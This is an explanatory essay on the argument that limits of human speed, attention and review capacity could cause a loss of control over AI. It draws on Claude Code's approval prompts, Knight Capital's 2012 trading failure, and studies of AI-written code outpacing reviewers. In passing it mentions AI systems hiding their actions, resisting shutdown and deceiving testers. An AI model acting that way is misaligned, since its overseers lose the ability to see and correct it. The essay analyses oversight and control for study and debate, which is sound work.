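# Human limits and the argument that people will lose control of AI

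## The argument, its premises and its terms

The argument from human limits is one explanation of why people might lose control of artificial intelligence. People read slowly, tire of watching and understand only so much. AI systems already produce some kinds of work faster than anyone can examine it, and developers are building systems that do harder work with less direction. According to the argument, if nobody can check what such systems do, nobody can correct them, and people will eventually lose control of them. The reasoning goes back at least to the mathematician Norbert Wiener. Experts disagree widely about the conclusion, with some considering it implausible and others considering it likely enough to need preparation now.

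A small version of the situation comes up every day in software work. Claude Code is a coding tool made by the AI company Anthropic. A programmer gives it a task, and it writes code, runs commands and changes files until it has finished. By default, it originally asked the programmer for approval before running a command or modifying a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, people clicked "approve" so often that they stopped paying close attention. The tool can have its next request ready almost as soon as the last one has run, but the person has to read a line of code, work out what it would do to the machine, and decide, perhaps hundreds of times a day. One engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* runs three or four sessions at once and says he does not want to sit there clicking.

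According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this figure alone doesn't show how well people check them. To test this, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and Anthropic has since made it the default for most individual and team subscribers.

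Anthropic ran the study to support a change to its own product, the testers had no code of their own at stake, and nobody timed their reading, so the result is better evidence that people stop looking than that they cannot keep up. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, but only 3% of its single requests, which suggests that they push back when a question seems worth reading. The 89% is about as strong evidence against the argument as the 13.6% is for it. Still, the example contains most of the argument's elements: a person with limited attention, a faster machine, an automated substitute for the person, and users who would rather not be asked (a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off). It does not show a loss of control, since the programmer can still close the program.

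### Oversight and control

An AI agent, such as Claude Code, is an AI system that carries out many steps towards a goal, using tools, without a person directing each step. This definition leaves open whether anyone is watching the agent. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that over 100 experts helped to produce, defines an agent more narrowly, as a system that pursues goals through complex tasks, using tools, "with little to no human oversight". *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a list of research priorities from a conference of AI scientists, uses the same phrase. We don't include that phrase in our definition because it would assume what proponents of the argument have to show, which is that there is little oversight.

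Oversight means that people monitor a system's behaviour, judge it, and can correct or stop it. The overseer is whoever has that responsibility. All three parts are necessary, because people who cannot intervene are not overseeing the system, even if they understand what it is doing, and the ability to stop it helps little if they cannot tell when to use it.

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control from oversight by timing and purpose, though laws and standards often treat the two as the same thing. Control covers the technical and operational measures that people take before or while a system runs to prevent failures. Oversight happens after the fact, or at the level of policy and management, to detect failures, repair them, or give someone a reason to prevent the next one. A car's fuel injection works too quickly for anyone to supervise, so engineers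 control it by building in limits in advance. A bank exercises oversight when it discovers a fraudulent payment the next day and reverses it, which works because the reversal costs the bank little. Oversight that is supposed to prevent harm must be combined with control, because an alarm that flags odd behaviour helps only if somebody can then step in.

Manheim and Homewood acknowledge that the distinction between control and oversight is not perfectly clear. A production line with a human inspector at the end can count as an automated process under oversight or as one larger system with a control inside it. The programmer approving commands is a similar case. This arrangement, in which a person reviews and approves actions before they take effect, is called "human in the loop". They classify it as control, but warn that when nobody has designed the system around that person's judgement,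 the result is only "a veneer of human oversight".

Human limits affect oversight directly, because a person has to notice a failure and understand it. They affect preventive control only where it relies on someone's judgement in the moment. A constraint built in beforehand doesn't depend on anyone staying attentive, but its designers must have foreseen the situations in which it has to hold. Manheim and Homewood regard that as routine for narrow systems and as an open problem for general ones.

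The argument has more need of a second, wider meaning of "control". Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goals must also be ones that would not come about anyway, so someone who wants the sun to rise does not control the sunrise. A lottery winner also lacks control, because they got the result they wanted without a reliable means of getting it. On this view, control is a condition that people are in, and power over other things matters only so far as it helps them get what they want. Their example is a farmer who cannot cook and so goes hungry despite a great harvest.

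Chin and colleagues list several requirements for being in control, including a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Human oversight is one way to run such a loop, but their definition does not require it. They argue that people might keep control of what they care about without directly controlling AI systems.

The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defined control as the ability to exercise oversight over an AI system and to adjust or halt its behaviour. Under that definition, a failure of oversight is already a loss of control, so there is nothing further to argue about. Under the wider definition, someone who claims that failed oversight leads to lost control has to show how. The wider definition seems better suited to the dispute, since sceptics mostly accept that people cannot check everything but deny that disaster follows. From here on, "control"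 therefore has the wider meaning, and measures that prevent failures in advance are mostly called "restrictions".

In their wider definition, Chin and colleagues leave the meanings of "plausibly" and "reliably" to context, and they accept that people have been losing control in this sense for a long time. Courts swamped with fake evidence generated by AI would be an example. A reader worried about human extinction may find this definition too broad, because it seems to cover almost any trouble with software.

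### Loss of control

Bengio and colleagues add the missing requirement about severity. Their main text defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. Their glossary uses the slightly looser phrase "no clear path" to regaining control. This definition excludes the court with too many exhibits, so long as the court can recover by changing its rules of evidence, and an agent that deletes the wrong files before its owner shuts it down.

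The definition of loss of control does not require harm. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 makes a comparison with computer viruses, which have long spread in large numbers, almost irreversibly, without making the internet collapse. The wording of the definition is not settled. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviewed the AI literature and other safety-critical industries and found no common definition clear enough to act on, although a Californian statute and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already refer to loss of control.

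Loss of control can be active or passive. In active loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, for instance by hiding what they are doing or making themselves hard to shut down. In passive loss of control, people hand over important decisions and come to rely on systems they no longer effectively direct, even though the systems do nothing to undermine control. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* describes two ways this can happen. The systems' decisions may be "too opaque, complex, or fast" for meaningful oversight, or people may stop overseeing the systems because they trust them and nobody requires them to check.

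That first route is nearly a one-sentence summary of the argument from human limits, but the same report says that passive scenarios have received particularly limited study. The 2026 edition confines its main discussion of loss of control to the active kind. Much of the best-known evidence about loss of control, such as experiments in which models deceive their testers, is therefore only indirectly relevant to the argument. A slow or inattentive overseer is easier to deceive, but this evidence does not show that people will drift into dependence on systems they cannot check.

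Some authors use an even stronger notion. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) records the term "control inversion" for cases where the AI comes to control the people who were supposed to control it. The argument does not require control inversion because, as Chin and colleagues point out, people can lose control without anything else gaining it.

The last term is misalignment, a system's tendency to act against the intentions of its developers, its users or society. Misalignment doesn't require ill will. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place, because it had learned the wrong lesson from its training. Human limits can also contribute to misalignment. The 2025 *International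 AI Safety Report* notes that when researchers trained a system on feedback from people who were short of time, its summaries of texts became more convincing but less accurate. People who cannot judge a system's work properly may therefore train it to behave badly, as well as fail to notice when it does.

### The argument in five premises

The argument below is a reconstruction, and no single author states it in quite this form. It separates claims that are usually made together, so that a reader can accept some and reject others.

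1. People have limited speed, attention and understanding, and these grow little.
2. AI systems come to exceed what people can check.
3. Neither help from machines nor restrictions on the systems make up the shortfall.
4. People deploy such systems widely all the same.
5. Some of the systems then act against human interests in ways that people cannot correct.

Therefore people lose control.

Someone could accept the first three premises and still reject the conclusion. Suppose that AI systems exceed every overseer's abilities and that no remedy closes the gap. People might keep those systems in the laboratory, or use them only where mistakes do little harm, and then premise 4 would be false. Or people might deploy the systems everywhere and find that they work, in which case premise 5 and the conclusion are both false. For example, a company has poor oversight of its payroll software if no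 employee understands it, but the company still gets what it wanted if the software pays the right wages every month.

A proponent will answer that this is luck. If nobody can check the payroll software, nobody can tell whether it works reliably or has only worked so far, and the company will discover a failure too late to do much about it. This is a serious reply, but it shows only that people would be running a risk they could not measure. The size of that risk depends on how often uncheckable systems go wrong and whether people can recover when they do, and we can't infer either from the limits of human attention.

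The first four premises don't require superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at all cognitive work) or malice. A coding assistant and a tired programmer are enough to illustrate them. Premise 5 is the first that requires a machine to act against human interests, and the first for which the machine's capability might matter. A system must be very capable to prevent correction by resisting it. But correction might also fail with a fairly ordinary system if too much depends on it for anyone to switch it off, which is roughly the position of Chin and colleagues.

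Proponents sometimes state the argument less cautiously. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy considers systems in which a human brain and an AI share control. He expects the human part to drop out, openly or in effect, because it could not keep up and would have nothing of value to offer once the AI became superintelligent. In this version, premises 2 and 3 almost follow from the meaning of "superintelligent", but a sceptic can reject the argument by doubting that anyone will build such a system. The five-premise version is less open to that objection, though it can fail at more points.

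The evidence on premises 1 and 2 is difficult to separate, because a limit matters only relative to some demand. The next four sections therefore discuss both premises together, each covering one kind of limit: speed, the volume of work, the decline of attention and skill in people who watch reliable machines, and the judging of work that the reviewer could not have done. Formal results about oversight are relevant to premise 2 and to how far any remedy could go. Premise 3 depends on how well the two main remedies work. These are AI systems that help people to oversee other AI systems, and restrictions on what systems may do, and each has its own section. Premise 4 is a claim about incentives and habits, which the section on why people may give up oversight they could keep examines. Premise 5 and the step to the conclusion come last because they depend on different facts: what the systems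 can do, whether they tend to do it, what access people have given them, and how much is lost when control fails at one level and holds at another.

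## When machines act faster than people can respond

Wiener (1960) argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that people could lose effective control of their machines simply by being slow. His main example of a learning machine was a program that played checkers.

### Wiener's argument

Wiener rejected the idea, common at the time, that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. He also rejected the conclusion many drew from it, that a machine's makers can step in whenever they like. Part of his case was the checkers program, which scored each possible move by adding up weighted factors, such as pieces won and freedom to move, and occasionally adjusted the weights to fit the games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

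Wiener first argues that a machine can outdo people at a task just by being faster and more precise over a limited range, without being more intelligent than its programmer.

He grants that people can probably work out any machine's behaviour sooner or later, but nothing guarantees that they will do so before the machine has finished, or even within a given number of years. Their criticism may be correct but come too late to matter.

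The last step is that people act by feedback. They do something, sense the result and correct course. To control a machine, a person therefore needs both the power to change what it is doing and timely information that a change is needed. Wiener compares the lack of that information to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles and motor nerves may be sound, but the patient cannot stand up for lack of any sense of the body's position.

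He gives two examples. A car may run into a wall before the driver can react to what they sense. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output may make so many unsaleable bottles that its owner goes bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

The bottle factory is the more instructive of the two because nothing in it has to happen very fast. The owner could have turned the machines off on any afternoon, but news from the market arrived slowly. The important factor is therefore how much the machine does before the relevant information reaches someone who can use it. Wiener says the same kind of trouble arises whenever two operators work on very different time scales, whichever is faster.

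Wiener advised people who cannot interfere with a machine once it has started to be quite sure that they have given it the purpose they really want. In his later book *God and Golem, Inc.*, he added that people usually get what they want by comparing their progress along the way with what they expected, so they can turn back before it is too late. They lose that chance if nobody can inspect the machine until it has finished. He wrote that he would hate to ride on the first trial of an automatically regulated car unless it had a handle for taking over when he saw a tree ahead.

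### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who wrote the checkers program, replied to Wiener in the journal *Science* in September 1960. A machine "is not a genie", he wrote, in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will and, apart from the occasional malfunction, puts out only what people have put in. Any intentions it seems to have, he said, are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* quotes one sentence more fully, including the words "Wiener to the contrary".

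This does answer part of Wiener's article. Wiener compared machines to slaves, remarked that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together, and warned that machines were coming closer to ruling people as they improved. If a reader took this as a prediction of rebellion, Samuel could reply that his program changed its weights only because he had written a rule for changing them.

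Samuel's argument that machines have no will doesn't address Wiener's point about delay. The bottle factory has no will either, and every bottle in the warehouse follows from the owner's own instruction. A machine's behaviour can come entirely from its instructions, as Samuel claims, and people can still find out too late what that behaviour is, as Wiener warns. Samuel's objection to the genie comparison is also weak, because the magic in Wiener's stories causes trouble mostly by carrying out wishes too literally, which is also what a program does.

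Wiener seems to have attached little importance to machines having a will of their own. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a 1964 interview with U.S. News & World Report, he said that computers obviously would not declare war unless people created a setup in which they would.

Samuel did not change his mind. The abstract of Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes the technology as neither a myth nor a threat to man. In comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) described the later Wiener as having an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and judged his fears "largely unjustified" by events. The two decades of experience behind that judgment are fair evidence that slow human responses had seldom led to disaster, but they don't show that slow responses can't cause one, and computers in 1981 did far less without supervision than they do now.

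### How much happens before anyone can stop it

Suppose a system takes *r* actions a second, and people stop it *T* seconds after it starts to go wrong. *T* includes the time they need to notice the problem, decide what to do and intervene. The system completes *r* × *T* actions before it stops. At 10 actions a second and a delay of 60 seconds, it completes 600 actions, even if the off switch works perfectly.

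A long delay in noticing a problem can do as much harm as a machine's high speed. If Wiener's factory made one bottle a second around the clock, an owner who didn't notice for six months would end up with about 16 million bottles.

People can undo some of these actions, so their number alone doesn't measure the harm. If *p* is the share that nobody can undo, the number of irreversible actions is *p* × *r* × *T*. With 600 actions and a *p* of 1%, that means six permanent mistakes.

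Halving either *p* or *r* halves the result of the formula, but in practice *p* usually matters more. Speed is much of the reason for using a machine, so its owners give up useful work whenever they lower *r*, and they can't bring it anywhere near zero. They can sometimes bring *p* near zero with little loss of work, by keeping copies of files or holding payments for a day. Slowness also doesn't protect against a single action that is both irreversible and grave. A system that acts once a day leaves its overseers plenty of time between actions, but that time comes too late if one of the actions is to launch a missile.

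An action can become irreversible while people are still deliberating, for example when someone spends money they were paid by mistake. Reversing actions also takes work. At a minute each, 600 changes would take one person ten hours to reverse, so the problem is partly one of review capacity (the amount of work that the available people can properly check in a given time). The formula assumes that *r* stays constant while people are responding, which it probably didn't in the best-documented case below.

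### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital lost control of its order system for about 45 minutes. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled a case against the firm by the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight used an automated router to split customers' orders and send the pieces to exchanges. In late July its staff installed new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function had originally stopped sending orders once a customer's order was filled, but in 2005 Knight moved the part of the program that kept count, and nobody tested the function again. When trading opened on 1 August, the signal that activated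 the new code on the other seven servers activated the old function on the eighth, which kept buying and selling for customers whose orders were already complete.

The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades, or about 1,480 a second. Knight ended up with roughly $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold another $3.15 billion short (without owning the shares). It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

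As Samuel described, this machine had no will, and everything it did came from instructions that Knight's own programmers had written. Wiener's fear also came true, because the people in charge did not understand those instructions until the damage was done.

How the 45 minutes were spent gives less support to the idea that people are simply too slow. According to the SEC, senior staff noticed a large volume of positions building up in one account when the market opened. Staff seem to have spent most of the delay looking for the cause while the router was still trading. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. In one attempted repair, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which activated the old function there too and made the problem worse.

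Knight also had a much earlier warning. Beginning at about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning the error before trading opened at 9:30. Nobody acted on them, since Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. The machine's speed made the mistake expensive, but Knight had about an hour and a half to prevent it, which is enough time for a person to check a server.

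A machine could also have stopped the trading. Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the account where the unwanted positions were piling up, but had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. Its main tool for monitoring risk relied on a person watching a screen, and the screen did not show the limits. If the positions grew at an even rate, they passed $2 million within the first second. An automatic block at that point would have turned a loss of $460 million into a minor one. In 2012, Knight already shut down some of one trading group's strategies automatically when their profits or losses passed a limit, and an SEC rule required brokers to have controls to block orders beyond preset thresholds.

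In *God and Golem*, Wiener argued that fail-safe devices protect mainly against dangers people already understand. Knight's history partly supports this. In October 2011 the firm lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading, and it responded by fixing that particular fault. But a cap on total exposure limits losses even when nobody foresaw their cause. Its designers only need to know what kind of damage they want to avoid, which is fairly obvious in a trading firm but not in many other settings.

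### Slowing machines to human pace

Stock exchanges have gone further and built pauses into the market itself. American market-wide circuit breakers halt trading in all stocks for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 share index falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. At 20%, the market closes for the day. Late in the afternoon, only the 20% rule applies. Trading halted four times under these rules in March 2020. During a 15-minute halt, *r* is zero for everybody, and people have time to find out what is happening.

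This is good evidence that people don't always have to act at the machine's speed, because they can make the machine pause. A market-wide halt would not have saved Knight, since the index fell nowhere near 7% that morning. But a firm can build a similar safeguard for its own systems, and the limit that Knight lacked would have been one.

Some features of markets make pausing easier than it might be elsewhere. Exchanges can stop trading by refusing orders. A halt applies to every trader, so nobody falls behind a rival by obeying it, whereas a company that slows only its own systems may come under competitive pressure to speed them up again. A stopped market is also reasonably safe, but a car halfway through a bend, an aircraft or an electricity grid cannot do nothing for 15 minutes. Designers of such systems need a safe way of stopping them as well as a signal to stop.

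### When events as a whole speed up

Some researchers worry about the pace of events in general, not just about single machines that outpace the people responsible for them. AI Impacts published *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, written mainly by Katja Grace with two colleagues, in 2024. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, which covers human extinction and comparable catastrophes.) It argues roughly that AI may bring very rapid technological and social change. People need time to notice problems, understand them and choose a response, so faster change gives them less say over what happens. On this argument, events could become so fast that human choices hardly matter, and if people are not continually involved in choosing the future, it will probably be bad by their standards.

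The page illustrates this with a car's stopping distance, which includes the distance the car covers while the driver is still reacting. Perfect brakes don't shorten that part. Wiener used the same example, but here the car stands for civilisation, and the argument needs an extra premise about what happens when nobody is steering.

AI Impacts separates four kinds of speed that the argument might be about:

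- AI systems act faster than the people they replace.
- Developers produce new AI systems faster than people produced earlier technologies of similar importance.
- AI leads to other new technologies, such as weapons, faster than before.
- Society changes faster as a result.

Knight Capital is an example only of fast action, and circuit breakers address only that kind of speed. The other kinds happen over months or years, and the people who have to react are legislators, regulators and researchers. On the pace of AI development, the page quotes Joe Carlsmith, who wrote in 2021 that if highly capable systems arrive soon after the first serious warnings, research and decisions have less time to take account of those warnings. A legislature that needs two years to pass a law has a *T* of at least two years. Nobody can calculate the corresponding *r*, so the arithmetic is only an analogy here.

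The page also lists counterarguments. AI may not speed up progress much more than other technologies have, and deliberate steering may have had little to do with civilisation's survival so far. The second point applies to the extra premise and has some force, because people have never collectively chosen most of what happened to them, and a future that nobody steers could still go tolerably well. A proponent can answer that past changes were slow enough for people to adapt piecemeal, without anyone steering the whole. Two further objections are that the destruction of humanity would be an extremely rare event, which calls for strong evidence, and that the same reasoning would cast suspicion on many technologies without showing which are dangerous.

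The remaining counterargument is that AI speeds up risk detection and response as well as the risks themselves. In the simple model, these effects can cancel out. If a system becomes ten times faster and an automated monitor stops it in a tenth of the time, *r* × *T* stays at 600. The effects don't cancel out when a person has to make the decision. Suppose that a system takes 100 actions a second, that software notices errors and carries out the stop instantly, and that a person takes 30 seconds to decide. The system completes 3,000 actions in that time, and improving the software would not reduce that number.

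When people can't respond in time, software can decide when to stop a system by following a rule that people wrote in advance. This works well when a false alarm does little harm, and it would have helped Knight. It works less well when the right response is something other than stopping, or depends on facts that nobody anticipated. Knight's staff had to understand the fault before they could repair it, and when they acted without understanding it, they spread it to seven more servers. With faster detection, they would have known about the problem sooner, but they would still have had to find its cause.

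## When there is more work than people can check

Even slow machines can produce more work than the people responsible for them can check, if there are enough machines. An agent that makes one change to a program every 40 minutes leaves a person plenty of time to check each change, but twenty such agents make 200 changes in under seven hours. The limit is review capacity, which depends on how many people are available, how long they work and how long each item takes to check.

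### Checking a sample

Suppose one reviewer has 360 minutes a day and needs 10 minutes per change. They can check 36 changes, or 18% of the 200.

If no change takes effect without the reviewer's approval, the other 164 have to wait. After five days, 820 changes are waiting, about 23 days' work for the reviewer. The agents' owner has to wait longer, but no fault gets through unchecked. If the owner loses patience and lets unchecked changes take effect, some of those changes will contain faults.

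Suppose that happens, and the reviewer picks the 36 changes at random and spots 70% of the faults in what they check. The chance of catching any particular fault is 0.18 × 0.7 = 0.126, or about one in eight. If the agents make the same mistake in ten separate changes, and the reviewer's chances of catching each one are independent, the chance of missing all ten is 0.874¹⁰, or about 0.26. The reviewer therefore has about a 0.74 chance of catching at least one.

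Sampling tends to find recurring faults and miss rare ones. When a fault recurs, catching it once lets the reviewer look for other instances and correct the cause. But a fault that occurs only once has a seven-in-eight chance of getting through, and it may do serious and permanent damage.

The independence assumption is optimistic, because a reviewer who doesn't recognise a kind of mistake will probably miss it every time. If there is a 70% chance that they always recognise it and a 30% chance that they never do, the 0.74 falls to about 0.60. The 70% may be optimistic too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing defects that produced no visible error. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence about the specific change.

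The reviewer could instead spend 1.8 minutes on each of the 200 changes. This catches more faults than sampling if they still spot more than 12.6% of them at that speed, which seems likely for obvious mistakes and unlikely for subtle ones.

### Checking the riskiest work first

A sensible team would rank the changes by risk and review the riskiest first, rather than choose at random. If the 36 riskiest changes contain 80% of the faults, the chance of catching a given fault rises to 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, more than four times as high, with no extra work for the reviewer.

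This assumes that judging a change's risk takes much less work than reviewing the change. The risk is sometimes easy to judge, since a change to the payment system is riskier than a change to the colour of a button. But people often disagree about risk. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reports that reviewers who labelled 125 actions by agents agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

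Ranking also means that nobody checks the changes that look harmless, so the chance of catching a fault in one of them falls from 12.6% to zero, however often such faults recur. The team can reduce this risk by keeping six of the 36 checks for random picks from the 170 lowest-ranked changes. Each fault in a harmless-looking change then has a 2.5% chance of being caught, and the reviewer has an even chance of catching at least one after about 28 have occurred.

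Systems with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. Presumably the system that needed less review was better at identifying cases where it was likely to be wrong.

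Sending more work to a reviewer can make things less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* compares two safeguards, one that refers five actions a day to a person and one that refers five hundred. A reviewer with 360 minutes a day can spend 72 minutes on each action under the first safeguard, but only 43 seconds under the second.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double engineers' productivity within a year, measured by the number of pull requests each engineer got merged per month. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, which colleagues can examine before someone merges it into the shared code. The company gave the researchers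 its records of 196,212 pull requests but took no part in the analysis.

By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the figure for early 2025. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the increase didn't come from splitting work into smaller pieces. AI probably doesn't explain the whole increase. The researchers compared developers' output before and after they started using AI, allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, and their main estimate was that AI multiplied output by 1.46. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

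The number of pull requests at the company rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The table shows how review changed.

| Share of pull requests | Before | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | about 39% | about 21% |
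| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

People reviewed more pull requests than before, but a smaller share of the total, because the work grew much faster than the capacity to review it. For every 100 pull requests before, there were 310 at the end. By these percentages, the number with a written human comment rose from about 39 to about 65, and the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99.

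The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. These silent approvals weren't necessarily careless, since a reviewer may read a change closely and find nothing wrong. But the pattern looks more like the result of reviewers having a fixed amount of attention than of code suddenly no longer needing comments.

Pull requests at the company first took longer to finish, and then the company let more of them bypass people. Before the surge, 90% of the pull requests that got a written human comment were finished within about 63 hours. The time needed to finish 90% of them peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. For all pull requests, it peaked near 66 hours in 2025 and then fell, because fewer of them went through human review. Late in the study, the company began to send some pull requests through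 AI review and automatic approval.

He and his colleagues think the company was unusually well suited to AI tools, because it didn't limit spending on them and had many new projects. Output at a typical firm would probably rise less, so its reviewers would face less pressure.

### What a flat revert rate shows

Developers can "revert" a merged change that causes trouble by undoing it with another pull request. At this company, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, even as human review became thinner. Developers also did not seem to need more bug fixes soon after merging AI-written code, once the researchers accounted for how busy those developers were. The share of pull requests that were merged fell from 91% to 85%, which the researchers call essentially flat, although the share not merged rose from 9% to 15%.

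These results should worry proponents of the argument a little. If reviewers' comments had been preventing many serious faults, more should have got through when the share of changes with comments fell by almost half, and some should have led to reverts. Perhaps human review had never caught many such faults, the AI reviewers caught them instead, or the code had fewer to begin with. Any of these would mean the company lost less than the fall in human review suggests. He and colleagues take the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

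But people revert code only after somebody notices a problem. A security hole that no attacker has found doesn't lead to a revert, and neither does code that works today but that nobody will be able to repair in two years. If people read less of the code, they may also notice fewer of its faults after merging it.

The number of faults can also grow while the fault rate stays flat, because a company that makes three times as many changes then has three times as many faults to deal with. The researchers estimated that AI use increased each developer's reverts by 1.4 times and bug fixes by 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests in general. They couldn't tell how many of the extra fixes repaired old faults rather than new ones.

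The revert rate is least informative about rare faults. If one change in 10,000 contained a disastrous fault, the study would include about 20 such changes. Even if developers found and reverted all of them, the revert rate would rise by only a hundredth of a percentage point. The rate is fairly good evidence about common faults that show up quickly, but the argument from human limits depends more on rare and serious ones.

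### Other measurements

Results from other companies suggest similar pressure. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites 2025 data from Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring software teams, on over 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, but the average pull request was 154% larger and took 91% longer to review. Bug counts rose by 9%, which means fewer bugs per pull request if the bug and pull-request figures cover the same work. According to TechTarget's *Google DORA*, a later survey by DORA, Google's research group on software delivery, found that AI tools no longer delayed delivery but still affected the stability of software.

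The evidence from public projects on GitHub, a website where developers share code, is more mixed. He and colleagues found that AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from first human review to a merge or rejection. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from every agent it examined were merged faster, on average, than those written by people. The two results may be compatible, because He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size, whereas agents on GitHub may be getting smaller jobs. Studies also disagree about whether AI-written code needs more rounds of review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code, but He and colleagues found no difference.

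Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in fairly popular GitHub projects. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, and 59% of the rest had reviews only from AI tools. Much of this lack of human review seems to reflect which projects use agents. In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, 29% of the agents' pull requests went unreviewed, compared with 35% of the people's. Going by their counts, at least one person reviewed about 30% of the agents' pull requests in those projects and about 31% of the people's. The content of the human comments differed more. About 26% of those on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, compared with under 2% of those on people's work.

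On GitHub, human review of agents' work may instead be becoming more common. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that over half of the agents' merged pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards the roughly 14% that is usual for people's pull requests. Two of these researchers also worked on the company study, where human review became less common. The team warns that some findings change direction with the method of counting, for instance depending on whether the developer who set the agent to work counts as an independent reviewer. Still, the result is evidence that people sometimes respond to a large increase in machine-made work by checking a larger share of it.

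Some open-source projects also limit what they accept. According to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), their policies generally allow AI assistance but require contributors to disclose it, stay involved and take responsibility for the result.

There is less evidence from outside software. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, claims that one author can now generate more plausible-looking research papers in a weekend than a conference subcommittee can read in a reviewing cycle. He gives this as an observation about what the tools can do and doesn't count actual submissions.

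### Many agents working together

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents act too fast and on too large a scale for their overseers to keep up. Activity compounds with the number of agents. In the earlier example, doubling the number of agents from 20 to 40 halves the share of changes the reviewer can check, from 18% to 9%, and the chance of catching a given fault, from 0.126 to 0.063.

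Each check may also take longer when agents pass work to one another, because the reasons for a change may be scattered across several agents' records. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes the details a reviewer would need as dense, long, quickly generated and spread across components that can change or disappear. If a check takes 20 minutes instead of 10, one reviewer can check 18 of the 400 changes that 40 agents produce in a day, or 4.5%.

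Some faults arise only from how agents interact, and each agent may have done its own part correctly. A reviewer who looks at one change at a time could miss these faults even after checking every change. If every agent can communicate with every other, doubling the number of agents from 20 to 40 increases the number of pairs from 190 to 780.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) similarly argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that someone who can judge one agent's output well may not have time to judge the output of a hundred agents working at once. On this view, training reviewers better would help only to the extent that it made them faster.

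Oversight saturation can go unnoticed for a long time, because people can stop checking properly without anything visibly going wrong. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend setting a maximum load per reviewer. When the work exceeds it, the organisation has to slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. They also recommend planting known errors among the real work and counting how many the reviewers catch. The measured catch rate would replace the assumed 70%, and it may well fall as reviewers get tired of approving things.

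With these measures, a shortage of review that would have gone unnoticed causes a visible delay, so the organisation can decide what to do about it. The measures don't increase review capacity unless the organisation adds people.

### Moving people from production to review

One objection is that AI also gives people more time for reviewing. If agents write the code, developers can use the time they save to check it.

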